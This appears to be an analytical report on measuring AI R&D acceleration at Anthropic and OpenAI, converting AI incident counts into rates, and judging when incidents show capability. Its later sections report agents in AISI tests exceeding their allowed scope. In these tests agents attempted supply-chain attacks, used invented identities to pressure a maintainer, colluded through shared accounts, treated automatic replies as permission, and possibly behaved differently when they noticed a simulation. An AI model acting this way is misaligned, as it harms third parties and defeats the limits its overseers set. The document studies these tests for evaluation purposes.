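METR published a broader study on the same day in November, after about 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data. Its main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In the passages that Zvi quotes, METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

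The result depends partly on three unreleased models that METR included and outsiders cannot test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists them as Models 2, 3 and 4, with training completed between July and October 2026. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 without the newest of them in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the graph and found that, instead of a change of slope alone, a jump at Mythos, Anthropic's family of models above Opus, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fits well. The difference matters for forecasts because a jump adds to capability once, while a steeper slope adds to it every year. dprkay also suspects that two of the unreleased models are versions of public ones from the same pretraining run. If so, the later line is fitted to fewer independent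 models than the graph suggests. The confidence interval doesn't account for either problem, since it assumes that two straight lines describe the data correctly.

Besides AECI's bias towards easily checked tasks, METR acknowledges that unusually slow growth at Anthropic before October 2025 may have made the 1.9 figure too high. nostalgebraist's account implies such a slow period. If Anthropic was late in scaling up reasoning training, its old pace is a low baseline, and part of the doubling is Anthropic catching up with a change that had reached OpenAI a year earlier. However, 1.9 could also be too low, because METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently increased further.

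### Whether AI caused the doubling

METR, which had access to Anthropic's compute data, says it is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster scaling of training compute. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but that METR thinks they cannot explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

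Even if both numbers are right, AI did not necessarily double Anthropic's progress. If 80% refers to the extra progress, and the pace rose from 1 to 2, then AI contributed 0.8 of the increase and other causes 0.2. Without AI the pace would be 1.2, so AI multiplies it by 2/1.2, or about 1.67. Anthropic's threshold, as Cotra describes it, requires only that the total reach 2 and that AI be a plausible cause, so Anthropic could meet it with AI's own factor well below 2.

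The public cannot check the 80% figure. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), including most of the reasoning behind the figure and the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow future progress. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

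Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He also said that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

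Cotra offers a consistency check that needs no secret data. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software progress has to more than double for total progress to double. Let w be compute's share of the old growth in effective compute. Software progress must then speed up by a factor of

$$\frac{2-w}{1-w}$$

A share of one half gives 3, and the 56% from the first section's example gives 3.3. Cotra uses 2 to 3, partly to allow for uncertainty about AI's contribution. She then assumes that researchers' labour and experimental compute matter equally to software progress, so its pace rises with the square root of labour. Making software progress 2 to 3 times faster therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much effective labour. She raises this to about 10 because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out.

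The same model can also be run in reverse, starting from Anthropic staff's reports of their own productivity. The table assumes that compute's old share was one half and leaves out the growing difficulty of discoveries. The reports for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview come from Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, and those for the later models come from METR's study.

| Model in use | Reported gain in productivity | Implied pace of software progress | Implied pace of all progress |
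|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 2× | 1.4× | 1.2× |
| Mythos Preview | 4× | 2.0× | 1.5× |
| Mythos 5 | About 6× | 2.4× | 1.7× |
| Newest internal model, October 2026 | About 12× | 3.5× | 2.2× |

Taken at face value, the last row matches METR's estimate of the current pace. The first row is too low for AI to have caused most of a doubling that began in October 2025, months before Opus 4.6. This supports METR's view that other causes were important at the start, and it does not rule out nostalgebraist's explanation of the original change.

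The productivity reports are poor evidence. METR considers the informal Slack polls behind the 12× figure very weak, because staff put little effort into their answers and individual gains do not translate into equal gains for a company. Todd also doubts the earlier reports, because a METR study had found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. If the true gain in October were 4× instead of 12×, overall progress under the same model would be 1.5 times the old pace, and AI would account for only half of the increase needed to double it.

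### OpenAI's measures and Naam's objection

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) measures agent use, the work researchers do with agents and the resulting output. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that each researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent days per calendar day in October, 11 times as much as in May. The estimated success rate on tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, although some of this rise may reflect changes in which tasks researchers delegated.

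The capability index shows no comparable change. Its slope of 16.4 points a year is only 17% above Epoch AI's 14, and the two figures come from different versions of the index and different periods. A lag between agent use and finished models might hide some of the effect. Research might also depend on steps that agents don't yet speed up. OpenAI warned of this in an earlier report, from September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), and said it expected overall progress to grow more slowly than measures of agent activity.

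OpenAI also asked researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, they credited people with all of the ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas together with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. These answers are evidence against the view that AI had taken over the direction of research, but AI could still have greatly sped up the work by helping researchers test their own ideas faster.

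Naam, a technology writer, bases his criticism of benchmarks on OpenAI's internal data for the first seven months of 2026. Without human help, models finished only 86% of the shortest tasks, those that take a person less than 15 minutes. They succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes. Using Epoch AI's rule that five index points correspond to a doubling of METR's horizon, he would have expected about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, 16 times as long. He also notes that Anthropic's chart of AI's role in its research shows no task that AI completed autonomously.

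The gap is good evidence that an improvement in AECI doesn't produce an equal improvement at research. It is weaker evidence against an AI-driven acceleration, because a short horizon shows how capable models are at one kind of work, not how fast they are improving. Anthropic's staff also told METR that the speed-up came mainly from assistance, which doesn't require an agent to finish a long task alone.

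Naam's larger claim is that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That can be true even if METR is right about the past year, because AI could double the pace of progress once, and harder problems might then offset each further gain in research speed.

### Reporting a range

When an analyst knows compute only within some factor, the honest result is an interval for its share. Let R be the central estimate of the ratio between the training compute of a newer and an older model, and suppose that each model's compute could be off by a factor of u in either direction. If the newer model is ΔC more capable, the bounds on compute's share are

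$$\frac{k\,(\ln R \pm 2\ln u)}{\Delta C}$$

The error counts twice because the two estimates could be wrong in opposite directions. The table applies this to models that gain 0.55 units of capability a year while their estimated compute quadruples, with k = 0.168. The central estimate is 42% in every case.

| Possible error in each compute estimate | Models one year apart | Models three years apart |
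|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.5 | 18% to 67% | 34% to 51% |
| Factor of 3 | −25% to 109% | 20% to 65% |

An error of a factor of 3 in the compute estimate makes a one-year split of gains between scale and algorithms useless. A longer period helps because growth accumulates while the possible error stays the same. A compute share above 100% would mean that methods had become worse, which an analyst can usually rule out. A negative share means that the newer model used less compute, as GPT-5 did compared with GPT-4.5.

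These intervals still exclude uncertainty in k. Letting k vary from 0.12 to 0.20 widens the three-year range for a factor of 3 from 20–65% to 14–77%. However, if both compute estimates rest on the same wrong assumption about how efficiently the chips ran, that error cancels in the ratio between them.

Other facts can narrow the interval. A company cannot use more operations than all its chips could have performed during the training period, which gives an upper bound. A lower bound is harder to establish, but a disclosed model size or amount of training text can supply one. Whoever reports the interval should state whether the compute includes reinforcement learning and the training of any teacher models, since the two bounds may otherwise refer to different quantities.

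When an analyst cannot estimate even a rough interval for R, they can report how much compute the gains would have required. In the 2024 calculation, for example, compute would have had to grow about 30-fold a year to explain the acceleration. Readers who know more about a company's chips can compare that figure with what the company could have run.

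## Turning incident counts into rates

When developers disclose neither training compute nor methods, analysts sometimes turn to signs of how AI systems behave in use. The most visible is the number of harmful incidents. A rising count doesn't by itself mean that the systems have become more dangerous, because it is the product of three quantities:

$$\text{recorded incidents} = \text{exposure} \times \text{harm per unit of exposure} \times \text{probability of being recorded}$$

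Exposure is the amount of use in which an incident could have occurred, such as miles driven or conversations held. In this invented example, all three quantities change within a year:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 10 million | 40 million | × 4 |
| Harmful events per million uses | 20 | 10 | × 0.5 |
| Share of harmful events recorded | 10% | 15% | × 1.5 |
| Recorded incidents | 20 | 60 | × 3 |

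The number of incidents in the database triples, although harmful events only double, from 200 to 400, and the risk per use halves. These changes can't be inferred from the incident count alone, because many other combinations of the three factors would also have tripled it. The same difficulty arises in separating the effects of compute and methods.

The probability of being recorded is the hardest of the three to measure. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters between an event and a database entry. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that an AI system was involved, and make a record. The record has to reach someone who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition. The pass rates multiply, so small changes in them can have a large effect on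 the count. If half of events pass each filter, 1.6% of them end up in the database. If 60% pass each one, 4.7% do, and the count roughly triples with no change in the number of harmful events.

### What the databases collect

Two general databases rely mainly on the news. Volunteers submit articles, court filings and other reports to the AI Incident Database, and human editors group them into incidents. The OECD runs a monitor in which language models sort clusters of news articles into incidents, hazards (events that could have led to harm) and unrelated stories. A newer and narrower catalogue covers AI agents, systems that act through tools such as a browser or a command line. To compile it, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026, *The Agent Incident Registry*) searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories and researchers' blogs, and admitted a case only with a supporting quotation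 from a source they could retrieve.

| Database | What one entry is | Size in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | An alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system | 1,460 incidents (middle of the year) |
| OECD monitor | A harm, or an event that could have led to one | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (middle of the year) |
| Agent Incident Registry | An event, a campaign or a vulnerability involving an AI agent | 487 records (September) |

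Even excluding hazards, the OECD monitor is about six times as large as the AI Incident Database. Mengesha and colleagues think the two draw on much the same news, so a large part of the difference probably comes from how they select and group stories.

The AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents in October 2025 and added 260 more in well under a year. But an entry added in 2026 may describe an event from years earlier, so this increase measures the editors' output as much as recent harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, found that the yearly number of incidents involving generative or frontier AI in the same database roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025.

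Kumar and colleagues warn against reading their registry as a measure of risk. Real harm occurred in 184 of its 487 records, or 38%, but that share depends almost entirely on how the cases became public. Real harm occurred in 179 of the 202 records of attacks observed in the wild or failures without an attacker, but in only 5 of the 285 records of vulnerabilities that researchers disclosed or demonstrated. If more researchers looked for vulnerabilities, the share of harmful cases would therefore fall even if no agent became safer. The main group that they analyse consists of generative systems in which the agent itself acted. A single security blog supplied 75 of the 336 records in that group, and none of those 75 involved real harm. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their employer sells security products for agents.

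### From reports to a count

An analyst has to define the event before counting it. Mengesha and colleagues do this with a question of the form "Among [subjects] that [have an opportunity for harm], how many [risk events] per [period]?" In their main example, the subjects are conversations between Americans and chatbots, the opportunity is that the user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the risk event is a reply that encourages these or fails to discourage them. Because the question specifies the denominator, the analyst will notice if they divide one population's incidents by another's use.

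The next step is to remove duplicates. A search of the OECD monitor for this example produced 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers merged repeated entries and removed general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The monitor groups only articles that appear within four days of one another, so a lawsuit or a long magazine feature can make an old case look new.

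A single entry can also stand for many events. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries for 2025, and a language model estimated that they covered between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Nearly all of these came from two entries about patterns across large numbers of users. Kumar and colleagues reduced 602 candidates to 487 records by merging reports of the same event, and they count a malware campaign as one record however many victims it had. This makes the count consistent, but gives a campaign with thousands of victims the same weight as the deletion of a single database.

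Incidents should be dated by when they happened, because publication dates depend on news coverage. The choice of date can reverse a trend. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026), counts of self-driving car incidents by report date showed a decline, but one regression using occurrence dates showed a rise.

Dating by occurrence creates a new problem, which is that the most recent months always look safe because many of their incidents have not yet been reported. Epidemiologists correct for this with a method called nowcasting. If n incidents from a given month are known after d days, and a share F(d) of reports normally arrives within that time, the estimated final count is

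$$\hat{n} = \frac{n}{F(d)}, \qquad F(d) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln d - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the logarithm of the delay follows a bell curve. For self-driving cars, Abraham and colleagues fitted μ = 2.84 and σ = 2.59, with delays in days. The median delay is e^2.84, or 17 days, but some reports arrive years late. About 59% arrive within 30 days, so three incidents known by then imply that about five will eventually be reported. For deepfakes, which are fabricated images, video or audio of real people, the median delay since 2021 has been one day.

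For cars, they apply the correction only to the latest six months because 95% of observed delays were shorter than that. Their fitted curve puts the share at 82%, so either the curve overestimates long delays or the correction covers too few months. The delay may also change over time, for example when a new law sets a deadline for reports, and a curve fitted to old delays would then give the wrong correction.

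Nowcasting accounts for incidents that are reported late, but not for those that are never reported. If two databases found incidents independently, the number that appeared in both could be used to estimate how many both had missed. Kumar and colleagues reject this inference for their own sources, which overlap and are not random samples. Databases that depend on the same newspapers miss the same events, so their overlap makes coverage look better than it is.

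### Choosing a denominator

For self-driving cars, Abraham and colleagues divide the number of incidents by the miles that companies must report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. Between December 2020 and November 2024, cars drove 23.4 million miles in autonomous mode and the AI Incident Database recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. Because the count is small, the 95% interval is wide, at about 1.2 to 2.3. That interval covers only chance variation and doesn't account for some of the incidents having happened outside California, where all the miles were driven. Over these four years, the monthly number of incidents was flat and the rate per mile fell, but not by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.27).

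Nobody counts how many deepfakes people make, so the researchers estimated the installed base of deepfake software instead. They counted the stars that users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, had given to the eight main open-source deepfake programs. They halved each star's weight every 24 months to allow for people who stop using the software. They then used a regression to predict incidents from this installed base and the volume of Google searches for "deepfake", and measured excess risk as the part the regression did not explain.

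The number of deepfake incidents was close to zero until 2023, but the excess risk jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of data. Because there were so few early incidents, the March 2022 date depends on a handful of events. Stars are also a weak measure of exposure, because they omit people who make deepfakes on a commercial website, and because one person with the software can produce one fake or thousands. Abraham and colleagues therefore describe the result as a pattern of reporting relative to the availability of tools, which is a weaker claim than calling it a rate of harm.

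### A test against mandatory reports

California also requires companies testing self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days. This let Abraham and colleagues check their whole procedure against a nearly complete record. Their model assigns each month to one of six phases based on those of an epidemic, from no recorded incidents through rapid expansion to a rare and well-controlled problem. They applied the same rules to the media-based counts in the AI Incident Database and to the state's collision reports.

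The two series agreed on the phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. The monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12, and shifting one series by up to six months raised it no higher than 0.20. News coverage sometimes moved in the opposite direction to collisions. After the company Cruise suspended its driverless cars in October 2023, its collisions fell to almost none, while the number of incidents in the database rose because the suspension made the news.

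Abraham and colleagues conclude that their model, and others like it, are inadequate for judging risk without experts who know the technology and how people use it. As an illustration, they read the incident reports themselves and identify when Waymo and Cruise expanded in California. This reading is less convincing than their conclusion about the models. It assumes that a company's cars seldom become less safe and that incident counts therefore track miles driven, which is the assumption a rate is supposed to test.

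The researchers also used judgment to label deepfakes. Under the model's full rules, the period since March 2022 counts as "endemic and mitigated", but they chose "endemic and unmitigated" because no outside intervention had been shown to reduce the risk at a structural level.

### Grading the evidence

Mengesha and colleagues estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods and grade each estimate by the evidence for it:

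| Tier | Evidence | Example or condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement | Mandatory crash reports |
| 2 | Several partial sources combined | Survey results multiplied by population figures |
| 3 | A range from experts | No usable public figures |
| 4 | None adequate, so the analyst gives no estimate | Experts disagree, or their range exceeds a factor of 100 |

The result takes the weaker of the two grades. Tier 4 means that the evidence does not support even an order-of-magnitude estimate, which is itself a finding. Two of the paper's worked cases, AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms and deepfake scams, were unclassifiable, meaning that the direction of the trend could not be established. For the cyberattacks, the main source recorded 117 breaches at large financial firms in one year and 50 in the next, while breaches in the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The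 paper attributes the fall mostly to noise and to changes in which investigators contributed data. The source also doesn't identify which breaches involved AI, and failed attacks rarely become public, so exposure is unknown too.

The chatbot example reached tier 2. The researchers estimated that conversations about suicide or self-harm rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and that those with a harmful reply rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The share with a harmful reply therefore fell from 60% to 33%, a factor of 0.56, while the number with a harmful reply grew by two-thirds. The researchers call this combination "mitigating", a label that does not depend on whether the total harm is acceptable.

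To express uncertainty, they give each estimate a factor u, such that the true value has a 95% chance of lying between the estimate divided by u and the estimate multiplied by u. If the errors are independent, the corresponding factor for the change in the rate is

$$u_{\text{rate}} = \exp\sqrt{2(\ln u_H)^2 + 2(\ln u_E)^2}$$

where H stands for harm, E for exposure, and each counts twice because there are two periods. Their rough values of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure give 3.1. The rate could therefore have fallen to 0.18 of its old value or risen to 1.7 times that value. They report a 59% probability of "mitigating", 10% of "escalating" (rising harm per conversation without falling exposure) and 32% of no clear trend. Applying their stated rules to these estimates gives about 82%, 14% and 4%, so the published probabilities are hard to interpret.

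A more basic problem is that the errors are not independent, because the researchers calculated the number of harmful replies by multiplying the number of conversations by a failure share. Dividing by the number of conversations just gives back that share. They derived it from OpenAI's own tests of its default models, which gave about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October, and they applied it to every company's chatbots. The estimate of exposure also extrapolates from OpenAI's data. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and the calculation assumes the same share in every month since January 2024. The result is good evidence that OpenAI's models improved on OpenAI's tests, but weak evidence about chatbots in general.

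### An incident index and a usage index

Trout and colleagues attempt a rate for frontier AI as a whole. Their incident index averages four series:

- entries in the AI Incident Database that involve generative or frontier AI
- OpenAI's content-moderation actions, notices from users in the EU, and reports to the US centre for missing and exploited children
- Anthropic's account bans and its reports to the same centre
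- lawsuits over generative or frontier AI, of which they found 173 filed from 2023 to 2025

Their usage index combines Gemini users, ChatGPT users, daily ChatGPT messages, tokens processed by AI services, and companies' spending on model access. Spending gets double weight because the other four series mostly describe consumers. They scale each series to equal 1 in 2023 if it has data for that year.

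By 2025 the incident index had risen to 3.77 and the usage index to 19.26, so incidents relative to usage had fallen to about 20% of the 2023 level. When Trout and colleagues removed one series at a time, the final ratio stayed between 11% and 31%. When they removed two at a time, the ratio still fell in 35 of 36 versions. The exception excluded the public incidents and the lawsuits, leaving only the companies' own disclosures, which have little data for 2023.

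These tests show that no single series produces the decline, but the exact figures are doubtful. In a plain average of positive numbers, removing one of six equally weighted series can raise the result by at most a fifth, yet removing ChatGPT users raised the usage index by 74%, to 33.58. Series with no value for 2023 probably enter the index in a way other than the averaging described. Removing series also can't reveal a bias that most of them share.

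Individual pairs of series give very different results:

| Incidents | Usage | Period | Growth in incidents | Growth in usage | Final ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database entries | Companies' spending | 2023 to 2025 | About 2× | 25× | 9% |
| Lawsuits | Companies' spending | 2023 to 2025 | About 3× | 25× | 12% |
| OpenAI's moderation actions and reports | ChatGPT messages | 2024 to 2025 | 5.1× | 5.8× | 88% |

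The numerator and denominator match best in the last row, where both describe OpenAI, and that row shows by far the smallest decline. It covers only one year, but after two years of decline at that pace, the ratio would still be at 77% of its starting value. The two largest declines come from dividing mostly consumer incidents by business spending, which grew especially fast.

OpenAI's figures have their own bias, because a company that invests more in detection finds more violations. They also include harms that the company prevented. In 2024, OpenAI removed users' shared links in bulk when it withdrew a feature. These removals made up over 80% of the moderation actions it took on its own initiative that year, and Trout and colleagues excluded them.

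Even with a perfect usage index, dividing incidents by usage gives harm per use multiplied by the probability that an incident is recorded. If that probability had halved since 2023, a fall in the measured rate to 20% of its 2023 level would mean that harm per use had fallen only to 40%. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing underreporting outweighs the effect of greater media attention in the AI Incident Database, as AI failures become too ordinary to make the news. They also acknowledge that three annual values are too few to establish a statistical trend, that the incident index mixes actual harms with attempts and allegations, and that companies have reasons to hide failures in their own use of AI. Usage very probably grew faster than recorded incidents, but the 80% decline is not a reliable measure of how much safer each use became. Whether safer use would indicate greater capability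 is a separate question.

The ratio also weights every incident equally. Trout and colleagues see signs that the worst cases are becoming more costly, from a refund policy that an airline's chatbot invented in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. If incidents per use fell by 80% while the average loss per incident grew more than fivefold, the expected loss per use would rise.

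## Deciding when downstream indicators are evidence about capability

Even a carefully measured incident rate describes harm per use, which is different from capability. An analyst who wants to learn about capability from incidents can draw three conclusions, which need very different evidence:

| Conclusion | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Existence: a system can do something | One well-documented event |
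| Increase: newer systems can do more than older ones | Rates measured in the same way for both |
| Cause: more compute, or better methods, produced the increase | Systems that differ in only one of the two |

A dramatic incident is tempting evidence for all three, but usually supports only existence.

### What a single event can establish

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave agents a hacking exercise in a simulated network and let them use the real internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used invented identities to try to persuade a maintainer, who refused.

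This case shows that a mid-2026 model could plan and sustain such an effort without being told to. It doesn't show that the model could succeed. It also doesn't show that the model would behave this way in a commercial product, because AISI had switched off the developer's misuse filters. Anyone claiming that a capability exists should therefore state what the system completed, which safeguards were active and how much people helped.

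The absence of events is much weaker evidence. If a behaviour never occurs in n independent runs, the 95% upper bound on its true rate is about 3/n, so 50 runs without it are compatible with a rate of 6%. An evaluator would need about 3,000 runs to be 95% sure of seeing a behaviour that occurs in one in a thousand runs.

### Conditions for inferring an increase

In a test of agents, the rate r of harmful events per run is roughly

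$$r = a \times s \times (1-b)$$

Here a is the chance that the model attempts the harmful action, s is the chance that an attempt would succeed without safeguards, and b is the share of otherwise successful attempts that safeguards stop. Only s measures capability. Suppose an older model attempts the action in 10% of runs and would succeed in 20% of attempts, while a newer one attempts it in 2% of runs and would succeed in 80% of attempts. Without safeguards, the share of runs in which the action succeeds falls from 2% to 1.6%, even though the newer model is four times as likely to succeed when it tries.

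A change in the rate is evidence of a change in capability only under five conditions:

| Condition | What breaks it | How the problem shows |
|---|---|---|
| Known exposure | Use grows, or runs get longer | Reasonable denominators give very different rates |
| Stable detection | A new scan or reporting rule | Old events surface, or the count jumps on the day of the change |
| Unchanged safeguards and users | New filters, instructions or customers | The same model's rate changes |
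| An event that requires the capability | Weaker systems can cause it too | Older models cause it just as often |
| A comparison group | Nobody ran the older system, or people, in the same conditions | The two rates come from different definitions or places |

The incident rate per run depends on run length, which is easy to overlook. If an agent has a 1% chance of causing an incident in each hour, the chance is about 10% over a 10-hour run and 29% over a 34-hour run. A newer model that runs for longer would therefore have a higher rate per run even if its hourly risk were the same. Longer runs can also raise measured capability. AISI has found that raising the limit on an agent's compute changes both the difficulty of the tasks it can solve and how fast the frontier appears to advance.

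In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) arrive at a similar list from the example of self-driving cars. They examine data that companies collect to monitor a system or satisfy a regulator, and that others later use to compare systems. They add a problem that the table leaves out: the operator usually has the best data on exposure but also has an interest in the result. Excluding operators would often make a good comparison impossible, so they recommend disclosing the methods and replicating the results independently where feasible. The paper makes an argument about validity and reports no new measurements, so it doesn't indicate how large the errors are in practice.

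### Automated driving

Self-driving cars come closest to meeting the conditions, since miles measure exposure and human drivers provide a comparison group, but many of the public figures are still unsuitable. California's disengagement reports record how often a car's automated system gave up control during testing, but companies test on different routes and report differently, so the figures are a poor basis for ranking the companies. NHTSA, the national regulator, collects crash reports, but as Lin and colleagues point out, some are unverified, several can describe the same crash, and they don't include the miles driven.

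Abraham and colleagues used the AI Incident Database to calculate a rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles. The mileage is known, but there is no comparable rate for human drivers. Few collisions between human drivers make the news, so a human rate based on news reports would be far too low.

A better source is a study by Kusano and colleagues, which compared crashes over 7.14 million driverless miles in Waymo's cars with benchmarks for human drivers. Such a comparison also has to match road type, location and driving conditions, because a car that avoids difficult roads will crash less often regardless of its ability.

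The exposure needed depends on how rare the event is. If human drivers would be expected to have E crashes over the miles in question, and the automated cars have a fraction f of the human rate, their expected number is fE. The square root of a random count of this kind has a standard deviation of about ½. For an 80% chance of finding the difference with the usual 5% test, the two square roots must differ by 2.8 standard deviations, or 1.4. This gives

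$$E = \left(\frac{1.4}{1-\sqrt{f}}\right)^2$$

The table applies the formula to two illustrative human rates, three injury crashes per million miles and one death per 100 million miles. It treats both as exactly known.

| True rate compared with human drivers | Expected human events needed | Miles needed, injury crashes | Miles needed, deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% lower | 23 | 7.6 million | 2.3 billion |
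| 20% lower | 176 | 59 million | 18 billion |
| 10% lower | 744 | 248 million | 74 billion |

At these rates, 7.14 million miles is almost enough to detect a halving of injury crashes. It is far too few to compare death rates, because human drivers would be expected to cause only 0.07 deaths over that distance. Even with no deaths, it would take about 300 million miles to show with 95% confidence that the death rate is below the human one. This agrees with the hundreds of millions of miles that Lin and colleagues cite for severe outcomes.

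If self-driving cars crash less often than human drivers, that is evidence that they drive more safely where they operate. To show that their ability has increased, a company would have to compare successive versions of its software on the same streets. If it adds motorways or a snowy city between versions, the crash rate could rise even if the software drives better.

### Counting actions in AISI's July test

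AISI ran its exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions across nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The intervals below use Wilson's method, which is suitable for small counts, and assume independent runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs (95% interval) | Actions |
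|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% (11% to 35%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% (0.5% to 15%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% (0% to 8%) | 0 |

An agent that has created a false identity is likely to use it again, so actions within a run are not independent. Treating them as independent makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally prone to such actions, and the actions were independent, the chance that at least 17 of the 19 would occur in Mythos 5's runs would be 0.16%. If we count affected runs instead, the chance that at least 9 of the 10 would be Mythos 5's is 1.7%, about ten times as high.

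Even the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the exercise, with instructions for using its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them. If this overlap halved the information in Mythos 5's 43 runs, the interval for its share would widen to 9–42%. The AI Incident Database's *Supply chains* page lists the episode as one incident, so the same episode can count as 19, 10 or 1 in a statistic.

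The set-up also affected the rate. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the exercise seem impossible to the agent by permitted means. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, although some agents broke them when they had everything they needed. OpenAI adds that the instructions named the networks that agents were allowed to attack but did not explain how they could use the internet. If Mythos 5 received more of the faulty instructions than GPT-5.6 Sol, part of the gap between the models came from the test.

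The results suggest that Mythos 5 was more prone to such actions than GPT-5.6 Sol in this exercise. They cannot show an increase in capability, because the two models come from different companies and neither replaced the other.

### The same models in three tests

AISI's September 2026 simulation compared successive models from one company. Agents in it could attack software outside the scope of their task by slipping harmful code into a project that others rely on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

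If AISI gave each model the same number of runs, the smallest number that produces both percentages is 48, with 14 completed attacks for Astra and 3 for Sol. The difference of 23 percentage points would then have a 95% interval of about 8 to 38 points, so chance alone would probably not explain it. Even with no completed attacks in 48 runs, GPT-5.5 could still have a true rate of 6%, about the same as Sol's.

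In this comparison, exposure is known, each model faces the same kind of environment, and there are no ordinary users. Completing an attack requires both skill and a willingness to attack, and the percentages combine the two. Astra often asked for permission, received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval. The older models never asked, so the automatic reply could raise only Astra's rate. Astra still occasionally completed such attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only local parts of the environment were in scope. AISI's main reservation is that the models may have noticed that the environment was simulated and changed their behaviour as a result.

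The two models rank in the opposite order on OpenAI's own test, which gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra in none. OpenAI designed the test after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and the company may have been especially successful at removing that known kind of failure. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as Sol, according to OpenAI's safety report on the model.

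A third test, AISI's Zero Energy, measures success at a hacking task that the models were supposed to do. It simulates a company network with strong defences and no deliberate weakness. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12, and Sol never succeeded.

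| Test | What it measures | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's September simulation | Willingness and skill together | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI's scope test | Willingness to exceed limits | 48% | 0% |
| Zero Energy | Skill at an authorised task | 0% | 100% of completed runs |

Zero Energy is good evidence of an increase in capability, because every model attempts the task but only capable ones succeed. Eleven successes in 11 runs imply a true success rate of at least 76% with 95% confidence. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security-testing company Irregular, also finds that Astra does better than Sol at attacking real software, although most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved.

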